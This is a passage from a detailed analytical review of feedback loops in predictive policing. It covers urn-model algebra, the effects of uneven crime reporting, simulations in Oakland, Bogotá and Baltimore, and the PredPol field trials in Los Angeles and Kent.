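The pair with 609 and 379 records is the better test of amplification, because the first area starts with 61.6 per cent of the records, not far above its true share. With one visit a day and 1 per cent deletion, the formula for the average change predicts that the first area's share will be roughly a little over 90 per cent after 1,000 days. By then almost none of the original 988 records would remain in the urn.

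Ensign and colleagues say they obtained similar results without deleting any records. For this pair, the direction should be the same, but the effect appears to be much weaker. If all the old records stay in the urn, the first area's share rises from 61.6 to about 70 per cent over the same 1,000 days. The share still moves away from the true 56.7 per cent, but at this pace the second area would keep a substantial share of the patrols for many years.

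## How reports from the public limit the loop, and the bias they bring

In a real city, a district that no officer visits still produces crime records, because residents call the police. The urn has so far left these records out. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* adds the calls to the urn and assumes that the residents of each district report crime at its true rate. Under that assumption, even a small flow of calls stops either district from taking all the patrols. But people in some neighbourhoods report more of their crimes than people in others, which adds a separate error to the patrol plan.

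### The urn with reports

The officer still draws a ball each morning and visits the matching district. The difference is that reports now arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer happens to be. Let

- a and b be the average number of crimes the officer discovers on a visit to A or to B;
- p and q be the average number of crimes that residents of A and of B report each day;
- w be the weight of reports in the records, from 0 to 1, which leaves discoveries a weight of 1 − w.

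The table gives the average number of balls that one day adds to the urn. Mathematicians call it the replacement matrix.

| | Red balls added (district A) | Black balls added (district B) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | (1 − w)a + wp | wq |
| Officer visits B | wp | (1 − w)b + wq |

The two cells for the unvisited district are zero when reports are left out (w = 0), which gives the earlier urn, and positive when reports have any weight.

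A's share of the balls, x, stops moving when the new balls arrive in the same proportion as the old ones. This happens when

(1 − w)(a − b) x(1 − x) + w[p − (p + q)x] = 0

The first term is the drift from the discovery-only urn, which pushes the share towards the district where officers find more crime. The second term pulls the share towards p/(p + q), A's share of the reports, and the pull gets stronger as x moves further away. Multiplied out, the equation is a quadratic:

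(1 − w)(b − a)x² + [(1 − w)(a − b) − w(p + q)]x + wp = 0

At x = 0 the left side equals wp, which is positive, so the share rises. At x = 1 it equals −wq, which is negative, so the share falls. The quadratic therefore has exactly one root between 0 and 1. The share moves towards this root from either side, so the root is the long-run share of patrols in A.

Readers who use the solution printed in the paper need some care with it. Ensign and colleagues write the root as

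x = ν − √(ν² − wp/[(1 − w)(b − a)]), where ν = ½ + w(p + q)/[2(1 − w)(b − a)]

Subtracting the square root is correct when A has less crime than B. When A has more, b − a is negative, so the square root must be added. In the Oakland example below, subtracting it would give A a share of −708 per cent.

### From runaway loop to bounded amplification

The two busiest areas in the Oakland data have estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so the first should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols. Suppose that both officers and residents record crime at these rates, and that reports and discoveries carry equal weight. Doubling the first equation to clear the halves gives

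0.87x(1 − x) + 3.69 − 6.51x = 0

and the root is 0.599. The first area ends up with 59.9 per cent of the patrols, about three percentage points too many. The next table repeats the calculation for other weights and for two other pairs of crime rates.

| Weight of reports | Rates of 11% and 10% | Oakland rates, 3.69 and 2.82 | Rates of 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the true share) | 52.4% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
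| 50% | 53.6% | 59.9% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the bottom row is a runaway loop. In every other row the share settles short of 100 per cent, so independent reports turn the runaway loop into bounded amplification. The bound can still be a poor one. With a weight of a tenth, the second Oakland area has 43 per cent of the crime and gets 22 per cent of the patrols. (Since reports come from both areas and discoveries from only one, reports make up about 17 per cent of the new records in that case.)

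The row that applies depends largely on the type of crime. Police learn of burglaries mostly from victims, so burglary forecasts belong near the top of the table, while drug possession forecasts belong near the bottom.

In their abstract, Ensign and colleagues describe the result in stronger terms, writing that reports can "attenuate the degree of runaway feedback" but "cannot entirely remove it" without the corrections they propose. This is true if "runaway feedback" means any excess over the correct share, because the first term of the equation always pushes the share past the true value when crime rates differ. But the claim is misleading if readers take the phrase to mean that all patrols end up in one place, as they do in the paper's discovery-only result. With equal weights, the excess is never more than about 7.3 percentage points, whatever the two crime rates. It peaks when one district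 has nearly three times as much crime as the other, then shrinks as the gap widens. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that when they ran the Oakland urn with equal weights, the error was smaller than with discoveries alone, though the shares still settled at the wrong value, as the algebra predicts.

Reports also correct a skewed starting share, which the discovery-only urn could not do. If two districts have the same crime rate, the first term vanishes and the share settles at exactly one half, even if 60 per cent of the old records came from A. The speed of the correction depends on the weight given to reports. Suppose the department discards old records at a steady rate, so each lasts a year on average. With equal weights, A's share falls from 60 to 51 per cent in about three and a half years, but with a weight of a tenth for reports this takes nearly 13 years. Discarding old records helps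 here because the reports that replace them do not depend on past patrols, whereas in the discovery-only urn it sped up the takeover.

### When residents report at different rates

This assumes that the reports are accurate. Suppose instead that people in the Oakland area with more crime report it only half as often as people in the other area. The first area then has 56.7 per cent of the crime but only 39.5 per cent of the reports. With equal weights for reports and discoveries, its share of the patrols settles at 44.1 per cent, so the area with more crime gets fewer patrols. Discoveries, which caused the feedback loop, slightly reduce the error in this case. Giving reports more weight weakens the loop, but it also increases the effect of any errors in the reports.

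A call from a victim does not always become a police record, either. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) treats reporting a crime and entering it in the police database as separate steps. It gives the example of Kensington, where the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain at all. Forecasters can seldom correct for the two steps separately because police forces rarely provide the data.

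To measure how uneven reporting affects a forecast, researchers need to know how often people report crime in each part of a city. The US victimisation survey has no published figures at that level. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) therefore uses data from Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 to 18 per cent across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

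### Missing hot spots in a simulated Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues used these figures to build a synthetic city where they knew about every crime, reported or not. They worked in three steps.

1. They generated far more crimes than they needed, over 2,190 simulated days, with a model of the same family as PredPol's. Background crimes clustered around 14 points spread evenly over the map, and each crime could set off others nearby.
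2. In each district they randomly deleted crimes until the number left matched its population and victimisation rate. These were the true crimes.
3. They then kept each true crime with a probability equal to the district's reporting rate. These were the reported crimes.

Two districts illustrate the effect of the third step. Kennedy has about 1.09 million residents, of whom 13 per cent had been victims in the half-year. With the population scaled down to a fortieth to save computing time, Kennedy has about 42,400 true crimes over the six simulated years. Usaquén, with 502,000 residents and a victimisation rate of 18 per cent, has about 27,100. But victims reported 28 per cent of crimes in Kennedy and 13 per cent in Usaquén, so the police would know of about 11,900 crimes in Kennedy and 3,500 in Usaquén. Kennedy therefore has about 1.6 times as many crimes as Usaquén but 3.4 times as many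 reports.

Akpinar and colleagues fitted one forecasting model to all the true crimes and another to only the reported ones. They trained each model on 1,500 days of data, then used it to select the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime on each of the next 189 days, about 5.7 per cent of the city. They repeated the procedure 50 times, with new crimes each time.

The model given all the crimes selected about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model given only the reports selected, on average, 20.4 per cent of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy. In effect, it shifted hot spots to districts where people call the police more often.

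A second measure is how much crime a square needed to get on the list. With full data, the threshold was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in all the districts that regularly had hot spots. With reports alone, it averaged 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims reported 15 per cent of crimes, and 0.27 in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to attract a patrol. A simpler forecast, a moving average of past crimes in each square, produced similar gaps, so the problem does not come from PredPol's type of model.

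Akpinar and colleagues divided each square's score by the reporting rate of its district. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts close to the true number, but it often picked the wrong squares within them. In Usaquén, where the reporting rate is 13 per cent, every report then counts for nearly eight crimes, so a square can rise sharply in the ranking because a few more victims than usual happened to call. A proper correction would need the reporting rate of each square, and no survey is large enough to provide it. The Bogotá survey also asked people where they lived, which may not be where the crime took place.

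The survey may also be too small to show how much reporting rates differ between districts. If the interviews were spread evenly, each district had about 530 respondents and some 65 victims. With so few victims, chance alone would give the districts' reporting rates a standard deviation of about five percentage points. The published rates have a standard deviation of six, so much of the difference between, say, Usaquén and Kennedy could be sampling error. The simulation reliably shows how differences of this size would affect a forecast, but the true rates in Bogotá's districts may differ less.

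Both rich and poor districts of Bogotá had low reporting rates. Usaquén, which had the lowest, is one of the city's richest districts. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a low rate, at 17 per cent. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's crimes include more burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider too minor to report. Studies elsewhere have found different patterns. Isaac cites British research from 2002 in which unemployed and low-income residents were less likely to report crime. In an American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44 per cent of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings. A city therefore cannot assume that its poorest or most heavily policed neighbourhoods have the lowest reporting rates.

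This simulation does not include patrols. The model receives new reports each day, but its forecasts do not affect the crimes or the reporting rates, as Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, which presents their own simulation of Baltimore. All of the error therefore comes from the reports. It does not grow from one forecast to the next, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

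### When policing changes who calls

People's willingness to report crime is fixed in both the urn model and the Bogotá simulation. Akpinar and colleagues suspect that the police affect it, and Ensign and colleagues call the assumption that patrols don't affect reports a strong one. If patrols do affect reports, the reports become part of the loop.

The urn model can show how much this would matter. Suppose that residents of both Oakland areas report the same fraction of crimes when no officer visits, and that a visit doubles the number of reports that day. The extra reports come only from the area visited, in proportion to its crime, so they affect the loop in the same way as incidents that officers discover. The patrol share then settles at 59.9 per cent even if officers discover nothing themselves.

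Ordinary patrols probably have a much smaller effect than a doubling. If Levitt's city-level estimate for household larceny also held between neighbourhoods, the share would settle at about 58 per cent.

Police who work closely with residents may have a larger effect on reporting. In a 2015–2016 experiment in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, officers used spare patrol time at randomly assigned crime hot spots to get residents to work with them on local problems (Weisburd and Gill, 2020). *Re-analyzing the results of a community policing study* (2024), a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, reports that recorded crime rose as a result. The criminologist David Weisburd and his co-authors attribute the rise to more reporting, because it began with disorder, which people often consider too minor to report, and with domestic crimes, which victims often hide. After they adjusted for the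 increase in reporting, community policing appeared to reduce crime.

The researchers inferred this from the pattern of offences, since nobody counted the crimes that went unreported, and they concede that Brooklyn Park may not be typical. But if they are right, forecasting software would have scored those hot spots higher after a programme that made them safer. The bias would also be hard to notice, because the new records would all be genuine calls from the public.

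Police misconduct may instead reduce calls from the public. The best-known evidence comes from Milwaukee, where off-duty white officers beat Frank Jude, a Black man, in 2004. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk estimated in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016) that residents made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls in the year after local newspapers reported the beating than they otherwise would have. The largest drop was in Black neighbourhoods. The historian Amanda Seligman puts the total for that year at 110,000 calls, so about a sixth of the expected calls were missing.

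The finding may not hold, and the estimate of 22,200 calls is too fragile to rely on. Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that the result depended on one unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story appeared. Without that week, the same analysis found no statistically significant change in calls. In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020), Desmond and colleagues thanked him for identifying a potential outlier that deserved scrutiny.

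A fall in calls is also hard to interpret, because people may be reporting less or may have less to report. Desmond and colleagues controlled for crime, but researchers usually know only about crimes that someone reported or an officer witnessed. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by using data from 13 large American cities with microphones that detect gunfire whether or not anyone calls. It divides the number of emergency calls by the number of detected gunshots. This ratio fell by more than half after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, and it stayed low for the rest of the year.

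That figure overstates the change in reporting. According to the 2023 manuscript by Ang and colleagues, detected gunshots more than doubled in the weeks after the murder, while calls fell by nearly a quarter. Most emergency calls have nothing to do with gunfire, so a doubling of gunshots would have halved the ratio even if people had kept calling about everything else as before. The fall in calls is better evidence, and two other findings support it. Calls about gunshots rose for about four weeks but then dropped rapidly. In the national victimisation survey, people who had not reported a crime became more likely to give mistrust of the police or fear of harassment as the reason.

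Ang and colleagues found similar declines in neighbourhoods with Black, Hispanic and white majorities, so the effect on the order of a patrol list may have been small. They also found little sign of a decline after less publicised police killings. A drop in only one area would distort patrols more. If residents of the busier Oakland area stopped making one call in six and the forecast used only reports, that area's share of patrols would fall from 56.7 to 52.2 per cent. This error is larger than the one the loop produces when discoveries have half the weight, and it is in the opposite direction.

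A police department would have trouble detecting such a drop from its own data, because fewer calls look the same as less crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes an audit that compares areas with similar crime records and flags those that diverge. It lists trust in institutions and the intensity of policing among the possible causes. But the method uses only crime records, and the paper cautions that a flag does not prove that crime is missing from them. To find out whether people in a flagged area have stopped calling, the city would still have to ask them or use a measure that does not depend on calls.

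## How the forecasting method and the number of patrols change the loop

The evidence so far doesn't show whether the loop is specific to PredPol's software. Lum and Isaac tested only the ETAS model, and the urn has no forecasting model. A police department that gives up PredPol will probably go back to density maps, which would change little if the maps produce the same loop. Four simulations published since 2022 address this question by varying the forecasting method, the amount of crime that patrols discover, or the rule that turns a forecast into a patrol plan.

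### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

Baltimore's police began using predictive policing around 2018. Semsar and colleagues tested three methods on 207,447 crime records from the city's open-data site. One was PredPol's ETAS model, which gives recent crimes extra weight. The other two were density maps, which stood in for hot spots policing and counted every crime in their time window equally. Both maps used kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on the map at each crime and adds the bumps together. One map used only the past month of records, and the other used the same history as PredPol, going back to January 2018.

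Each run covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. On the first day, every method received the complete records of earlier crime. From then on, a crime entered the data only if an officer discovered it or a resident reported it. The chance of discovery was

1 − (1 − p)^k

where k is the number of officers in the neighbourhood that day and p is the chance that any one of them notices the crime, which Semsar and colleagues set at 0.5. In half of the settings, residents also reported each crime with a probability of 40 per cent, an average based on national survey data. The table shows what these assumptions imply if each crime counts once.

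| Officers in the neighbourhood | Chance that a crime enters the data, no reports | Chance with 40% reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 98.1% |

The researchers ran each method 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings combined the two levels of reporting with either 40 or 400 officers and data on either all crimes or aggravated assaults only.

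PredPol did best on average. Officers who followed its forecasts discovered the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, while those who followed the one-month map discovered the smallest share in six. PredPol also spread officers most evenly between neighbourhoods in six settings, and the one-month map spread them least evenly in all eight.

Semsar and colleagues compared neighbourhoods where Black residents were the largest group with neighbourhoods where white residents were. They measured the gap by the average share of officers a neighbourhood received, and also by that share divided by the neighbourhood's share of crime. PredPol had the smallest gap in five settings on the first measure and six on the second. The one-year map had the largest gap in six settings on the first measure and seven on the second.

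The accuracy result needs some caution, because accuracy here means the share of crimes discovered, which depends on how officers are spread out as well as on the quality of the forecast. Suppose two neighbourhoods have ten crimes each. Two officers in the same neighbourhood discover 7.5 crimes on average, but one officer in each neighbourhood discovers ten in total. A method that spreads officers out therefore scores higher even if its forecasts are no better. Semsar and colleagues found that more even patrols went with higher accuracy, which follows at least partly from their formula. They found no such link between accuracy and the racial gaps.

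The formula also affects what happens when a department has more officers. Suppose ten officers cover two neighbourhoods with equal crime, nobody reports any crimes, and the department starts with eight officers in one neighbourhood and two in the other. The officers discover 99.6 per cent of crimes in the first and 75 per cent in the second, so the new records split 57–43. If the department divides its officers by those records, the next split is about six to four, and the records after that are almost even. A large force corrects the error because extra officers in the same place find little that their colleagues have missed, an effect that is absent when the urn model sends out a single officer.

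Real patrols are probably closer to the urn model, since officers seldom witness half of the crimes in a neighbourhood. But the number of patrols still matters. Baltimore has more than 250 neighbourhoods, so 40 officers leave at least 210 of them empty on any day, and without crime reports those neighbourhoods add nothing to the data. With 400 officers, the department could cover them all. The loop would probably be weaker then, but all Semsar and colleagues say about the difference is that the link between evenly spread patrols and accuracy was clearer with more officers.

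### How fast each method amplified bias

All three methods showed signs of the loop. In the example that Semsar and colleagues mapped, with 40 officers and 40 per cent reporting, each method distributed officers less evenly on day 300 than on day 1. Hot spots policing is therefore not a safe alternative to prediction, at least in this simulation. The methods differed in how often the distribution became less even.

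| Settings (out of eight) in which the measure worsened | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness between neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share relative to crime share | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In their abstract, Semsar and colleagues write that predictive policing was fairer in the short term but "amplified bias faster". This is a reasonable summary of most of their measures. PredPol generally changed fastest on unevenness between neighbourhoods and on one of the two racial measures. Their more detailed finding that the one-month map had the fastest trend in racial bias seems to contradict the abstract, but it concerns only the other racial measure, the racial gap in police share, where that map changed fastest in five of the eight settings.

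The researchers ranked the methods by the absolute slope of each trend, so "fastest" can describe a gap that is closing as well as one that is widening. The one-month map's gap in police share changed fastest in five settings but widened in only two overall, so it was not widening in at least three of those five. In these cases, patrols were moving away from the racial group that had received more of them at the start and towards the other group. These trends could still be harmful, because if they continued, the gap would close and then open again in the opposite direction.

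The length of the history a method uses helps explain how fast its loop runs. After a month, the one-month map contains only records made during the simulation, which depend on where its own patrols went. On day 300, the one-year map still contains complete records from before the simulation, which dilute the records its patrols have added. It had the slowest trend in unevenness in six settings. Deleting old records sped up the loop in the urn for the same reason. PredPol used as long a history as the one-year map, but it gives extra weight to recent crimes, which probably made it more sensitive to what its patrols had just found.

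A long memory delays the loop without removing it, and 300 days may be too short to show where the slow method ends up. PredPol had the highest share of discovered crimes in four of the eight settings on the first day, but the one-year map was ahead in six by the last day. Semsar and colleagues decided against longer runs because the pattern of real crime would also change, making the two effects hard to tell apart. Crime also varies with the seasons, so even a run from January to late October has some of this problem.

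### The drift towards white neighbourhoods

When Semsar and colleagues gave PredPol data on only aggravated assaults, its patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods as the days passed. When they gave it data on all crimes, its patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The two density maps also moved that way in some settings.

The list of over-policed places also changed with the data. Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. With assault records, Downtown appeared most often among the most over-policed places, and the rest of the top ten were all Black neighbourhoods. With records of all crimes, most of the places that PredPol over-policed were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton, though the Black neighbourhoods of Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill were also on the list. With the same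 data, the density maps led to over-policing mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

These results suggest that the loop doesn't always work against Black residents. It amplifies whatever concentration the chosen records contain, and a count of all crimes includes many thefts, which may cluster around shops and bars rather than in the places with the most assaults. Despite the drift towards white neighbourhoods over time, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

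The simulation also has no independent measure of crime, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used for Oakland. Semsar and colleagues treat Baltimore's police records as a full list of the crimes that happened. If officers had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, the excess would count as real crime when the patrols were evaluated. In the simulation, residents of every neighbourhood also report crime at the same rate, and patrols deter nobody. The results therefore indicate which way the loop pushes patrols, but not whether the original records were biased.

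### Hot spots from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) tested PredPol's algorithm on simulated crime with no pattern, so any hot spot that emerged had to come from the system. They divided an imaginary area into 1,600 cells and scattered crimes over it at random each day, giving every cell the same underlying rate. The simulated police recorded some crimes everywhere, and more in cells where the model predicted more crime.

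The cells began to separate within ten days. By day 48 they formed two distinct groups, one with far more of its crime on record than the other. A few cells happened to have more crime than average early on, which raised their predictions. The higher predictions brought more police, who recorded more of the crime there, and the predictions stayed high after crime in those cells had returned to average. In another run, the researchers gave 32 cells extra crimes for the first five days, about double the normal amount, and then made crime random everywhere. The model kept predicting more crime in those cells.

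Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data. Two of their own tests suggest a narrower conclusion. When patrols added little to the normal level of recording, the two groups did not form. When patrols added no records at all, the model usually recognised the random crime as background and predicted no hot spots. The researchers themselves say that the reinforcement comes from the way police follow the forecasts. (They also ran the model on more realistic data with few crimes per cell. It reinforced itself less there, but its forecasts were also poor, and they call the result inconclusive.)

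In the simulation Chapman and colleagues describe, the extra recording rises gradually with the predicted rate, from zero for cells at least two standard deviations below the average prediction to a maximum at two standard deviations above. Semsar and colleagues raise a different objection, based on their description of the simulation as sending police only to the ten top-ranked areas. They point out that ten areas would then get all the patrols even if the model scored every area the same, so the hot spots might come from the shortage of patrols, whichever model is used. This would be a strong objection if the simulation assigned patrols that way, but it doesn't match the method Chapman and colleagues describe.

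A version of the objection still holds, because standard deviations measure how far a cell is from the average relative to the other cells, so the absolute size of the difference doesn't matter. If all the predictions lay between 0.99 and 1.01 crimes a day, the highest cells could still get the full boost and the lowest none. The rule can therefore turn tiny differences in predictions into large differences in recording, much as a top-ten list does.

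To separate the model's effect from that of the patrols, researchers would have to change the model while keeping the patrol rule fixed. Chapman and colleagues did not do this, but the Baltimore simulation comes close because it used the same discovery formula for three methods. The loop appeared with all three, so it does not depend on the earthquake model, although the choice of model affected how quickly the loop developed and sometimes which places it favoured.

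### How much more crime patrols record

She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, varied the amount of crime that patrols discover. FairSense is a tool for finding out which features of a machine learning system make it less fair over time. It simulates the system under many combinations of assumptions and then uses regression to estimate how much each assumption matters. In the policing case, an ETAS-type model chose 50 cells for extra patrols each day, using synthetic crimes generated as in the Bogotá study. The researchers varied three things:

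- the share of crimes discovered in the chosen cells, from 80 to 100 per cent;
- the share discovered elsewhere, from 20 to 50 per cent;
- how far the effect of a patrol reached, from one to three.

This gave 105 combinations and 2,304 simulated histories. She and colleagues measured unfairness by comparing the number of hot spots the model predicted in each district with the number it should have had, then averaging the differences between districts. That average rose from 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end. The discovery rate outside the chosen cells explained 69 per cent of the variation between histories. The rate inside them explained about 5 per cent, and the reach of a patrol explained almost none.

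The researchers varied the policing rate outside hot spots by a factor of 2.5 and the rate inside them by a factor of only 1.25, so the outside rate had more opportunity to make a difference. If only the ratio of the two rates mattered, the values they tested would make the outside rate explain about 15 times as much variation as the inside rate, which is roughly the observed ratio of 69 to 5. This result is therefore not strong evidence that policing outside hot spots matters far more than policing inside them.

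The important quantity thus seems to be how many times more likely a crime is to be recorded when a patrol is nearby. This recording ratio ranged from 1.6 to 5 in FairSense. In Baltimore it was 1.75 for a single officer when residents reported 40 per cent of crimes, and it had no upper limit when they reported none. Chapman and colleagues also changed this ratio to make the two groups of cells disappear.

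Evening out the ratio works against a department that wants to discover as much crime as possible. Among the best combinations that She and colleagues found, the fairer ones led to fewer discovered crimes, and the last small gain in fairness greatly reduced the number discovered. They did not check their simulation against real deployments, and they doubt that anyone could do so ethically.

### Ranked lists and proportional patrols

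PredPol and most hot spot maps produce a ranked list, and places below the cut-off get no extra patrols. The urn instead gives each district a share of patrols equal to its share of the records. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) simulated both kinds of rule in *Bias in algorithms* (2022). The simulation started with two districts that had equal crime, no reports from the public, and patrols split 20–80 for historical reasons. Under the proportional rule, the split stayed at 20–80. When FRA replaced that rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning model, the second district had all the patrols by about week 40.

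Naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one district even when the two districts had equal crime and started with equal patrols. In ten such runs, all patrols ended up in the first district five times and in the second five times. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Logistic regression, another standard method, behaved the same way.

FRA writes at one point that a feedback loop can occur only when a machine learning algorithm is used. Its own results show that this is true only if the districts have equal crime. When crime rates differed and residents reported little or nothing, the proportional rule also produced what FRA calls a runaway loop. (With a little reporting, the urn's algebra gives an extreme split that stops short of 100 per cent, so FRA probably uses the term more loosely.)

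The rules differ in how they treat a small lead in records. Suppose two districts have equal crime and no reports, and the first has 52 per cent of the records. Its share of new records will equal its share of patrols.

- A proportional rule leaves the lead unchanged on average, as in the urn.
- A model that overreacts to small differences might give it 55 per cent. The new records then increase its lead, and the next forecast increases it again.
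- A ranked list with room for one district gives it 100 per cent on the first day.

In FRA's second simulation, an earthquake model ranked 25 cells by predicted crime, and most patrols went to the top five. True crime was equal everywhere, but the old records showed 50 per cent more in five cells. After a simulated year, predicted rates had risen in those five cells and fallen in the rest, and the pattern persisted through the second year. When FRA started from records that matched true crime, the model still overestimated crime in the top cells after a year. FRA cautions that its simulations do not include human judgement, whereas real commanders can question a forecast.

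A ranked list also weakens the protection that reports from the public provide. The two busiest areas in the Oakland data have 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the proportional rule eventually gives the first area 59.9 per cent of the patrols, wherever they start. The result can be different if the department has one patrol and always sends it to the area with more records. If the second area is ahead at the start, it adds records in proportion to all of its 2.82 crimes, while the first adds them in proportion to only 1.85, the half that comes from reports. The second area therefore keeps the patrol indefinitely, despite having less crime.

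The first area would need more than twice as much crime to replace it. In general, a place below the cut-off must have more crime than a patrolled place multiplied by the recording ratio. FRA assumes that a police visit makes a crime five times as likely to be detected. If that applied to all records, a cell could have four times the crime of one on the list and still never replace it.

A longer list reduces the problem because fewer places fall below the cut-off, and if every place gets the same patrol, the ranking no longer matters. Few departments could afford to patrol every place equally, and the Los Angeles lists left out nearly every square. Leaving squares out may do little harm for burglary, because the recording ratio is probably close to one. An unpatrolled square then needs only slightly more crime to get onto the list, and chance will often be enough. For drug possession, the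 ratio could be very large, and a square that starts below the cut-off may stay there no matter how much possession occurs.

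## What field trials and deployment records show

Every simulation so far has had to assume how much more crime officers record where they patrol, and most have also assumed that patrols do not deter crime. Field evidence can test both assumptions. Several police departments have joined randomised trials of forecast-led patrols, and journalists have obtained millions of forecasts that PredPol sent to its customers. Most of this evidence concerns whether forecasts predict crime and whether patrols reduce it. Much less concerns how a department's crime records changed as it kept using the software, which is where a feedback loop would appear.

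### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

PredPol's founders ran the best-known trials. Two of the study's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company, and three more sat on its board of advisors. The other two worked for the participating police forces.

Mohler and colleagues first tested accuracy. In Kent, a crime analyst and the ETAS model each chose map squares for 58 days in early 2013, and officers saw neither set. In the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, the researchers scored each method on the days when officers patrolled the other method's squares.

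| Area | Crimes in the model's squares | Crimes in the analyst's squares |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 60 of 615 (9.8%) | 42 of 615 (6.8%) |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 39 of 576 (6.8%) | 23 of 576 (4.0%) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 46 of 986 (4.7%) | 20 of 933 (2.1%) |

The model captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much recorded crime as the analysts, although the Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task.

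The second test, on whether the patrols reduced crime, ran in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the model both produced a map, and officers received one of them, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked the same, and nobody on patrol knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days, 249 with the model's map (algorithm days) and 261 with the analyst's (analyst days).

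Mohler and colleagues report that patrols guided by the model reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, while patrols guided by analysts had no statistically significant effect. The 7.4 per cent comes from a regression of each day's crimes in a division on the minutes officers spent in the squares, not from a direct comparison of algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average patrol level of 31 minutes per square per day, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58.

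The researchers randomised which maps officers received, but not how long officers spent in the marked squares. Officers visited the squares when they had time to spare, and the lengths of their visits fit the pattern expected if new emergency calls kept cutting them short. Officers have more calls and less spare time on busy days, so days with little patrol could have more crime even if patrols deterred nobody. This should also have made crime appear to fall with more patrol on analyst days, and the estimated fall there was about half as large. But the difference between the two estimates is well within the range of chance, as Brantingham and colleagues later conceded.

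The randomised comparison found almost no difference in crime between algorithm days and analyst days. Foothill had 346 target crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. The trial was too small to detect a difference of a few per cent, so these figures don't show that the model failed, but they give little support to the claim that it prevented more crime than the analysts. Isaac cites a separate randomised trial of forecasting in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no statistically significant change in property crime.

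In Southwest, the model's squares contained 4.7 per cent of the division's target crimes when officers did not have the map and 3.9 per cent when they did. If patrols had fed the loop by adding many burglaries and car thefts to the records, the second figure should have been higher. The counts are small, 46 crimes without the map and 38 with it, so chance could explain the fall. A large increase is still unlikely, because a rough 95 per cent range for the effect of patrols on recorded crime in those squares runs from a 45 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise.

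### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

In 2018 Brantingham, Mohler and the sociologist Matthew Valasik used the same trial to look for racial bias in arrests. By then Brantingham and Mohler were directors of PredPol as well as co-founders. The researchers counted arrests for any offence and compared algorithm days with analyst days. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the figure for analyst days first, then the figure for algorithm days. The researchers scaled up the algorithm-day figures for North Hollywood because it had fewer algorithm days than analyst days.

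| Division | Arrests in the whole division | Arrests in the squares | Black people arrested in the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 and 1,092 | 33 and 61 | 2 and 9 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 and 1,531 | 34 and 57 | 9 and 15 |
| Southwest | 2,840 and 2,702 | 102 and 208 | 71 and 158 |

Total arrests barely changed, but arrests inside the squares nearly doubled. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the squares. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that predictive policing did not lead to biased arrests.

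The data are too limited to support this conclusion for the squares. Across the three divisions combined, the odds that a person arrested in a square was Black were about 1.4 times as high on algorithm days. But there were fewer than 500 arrests in total, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1, a range that includes both no change and a doubling of the odds.

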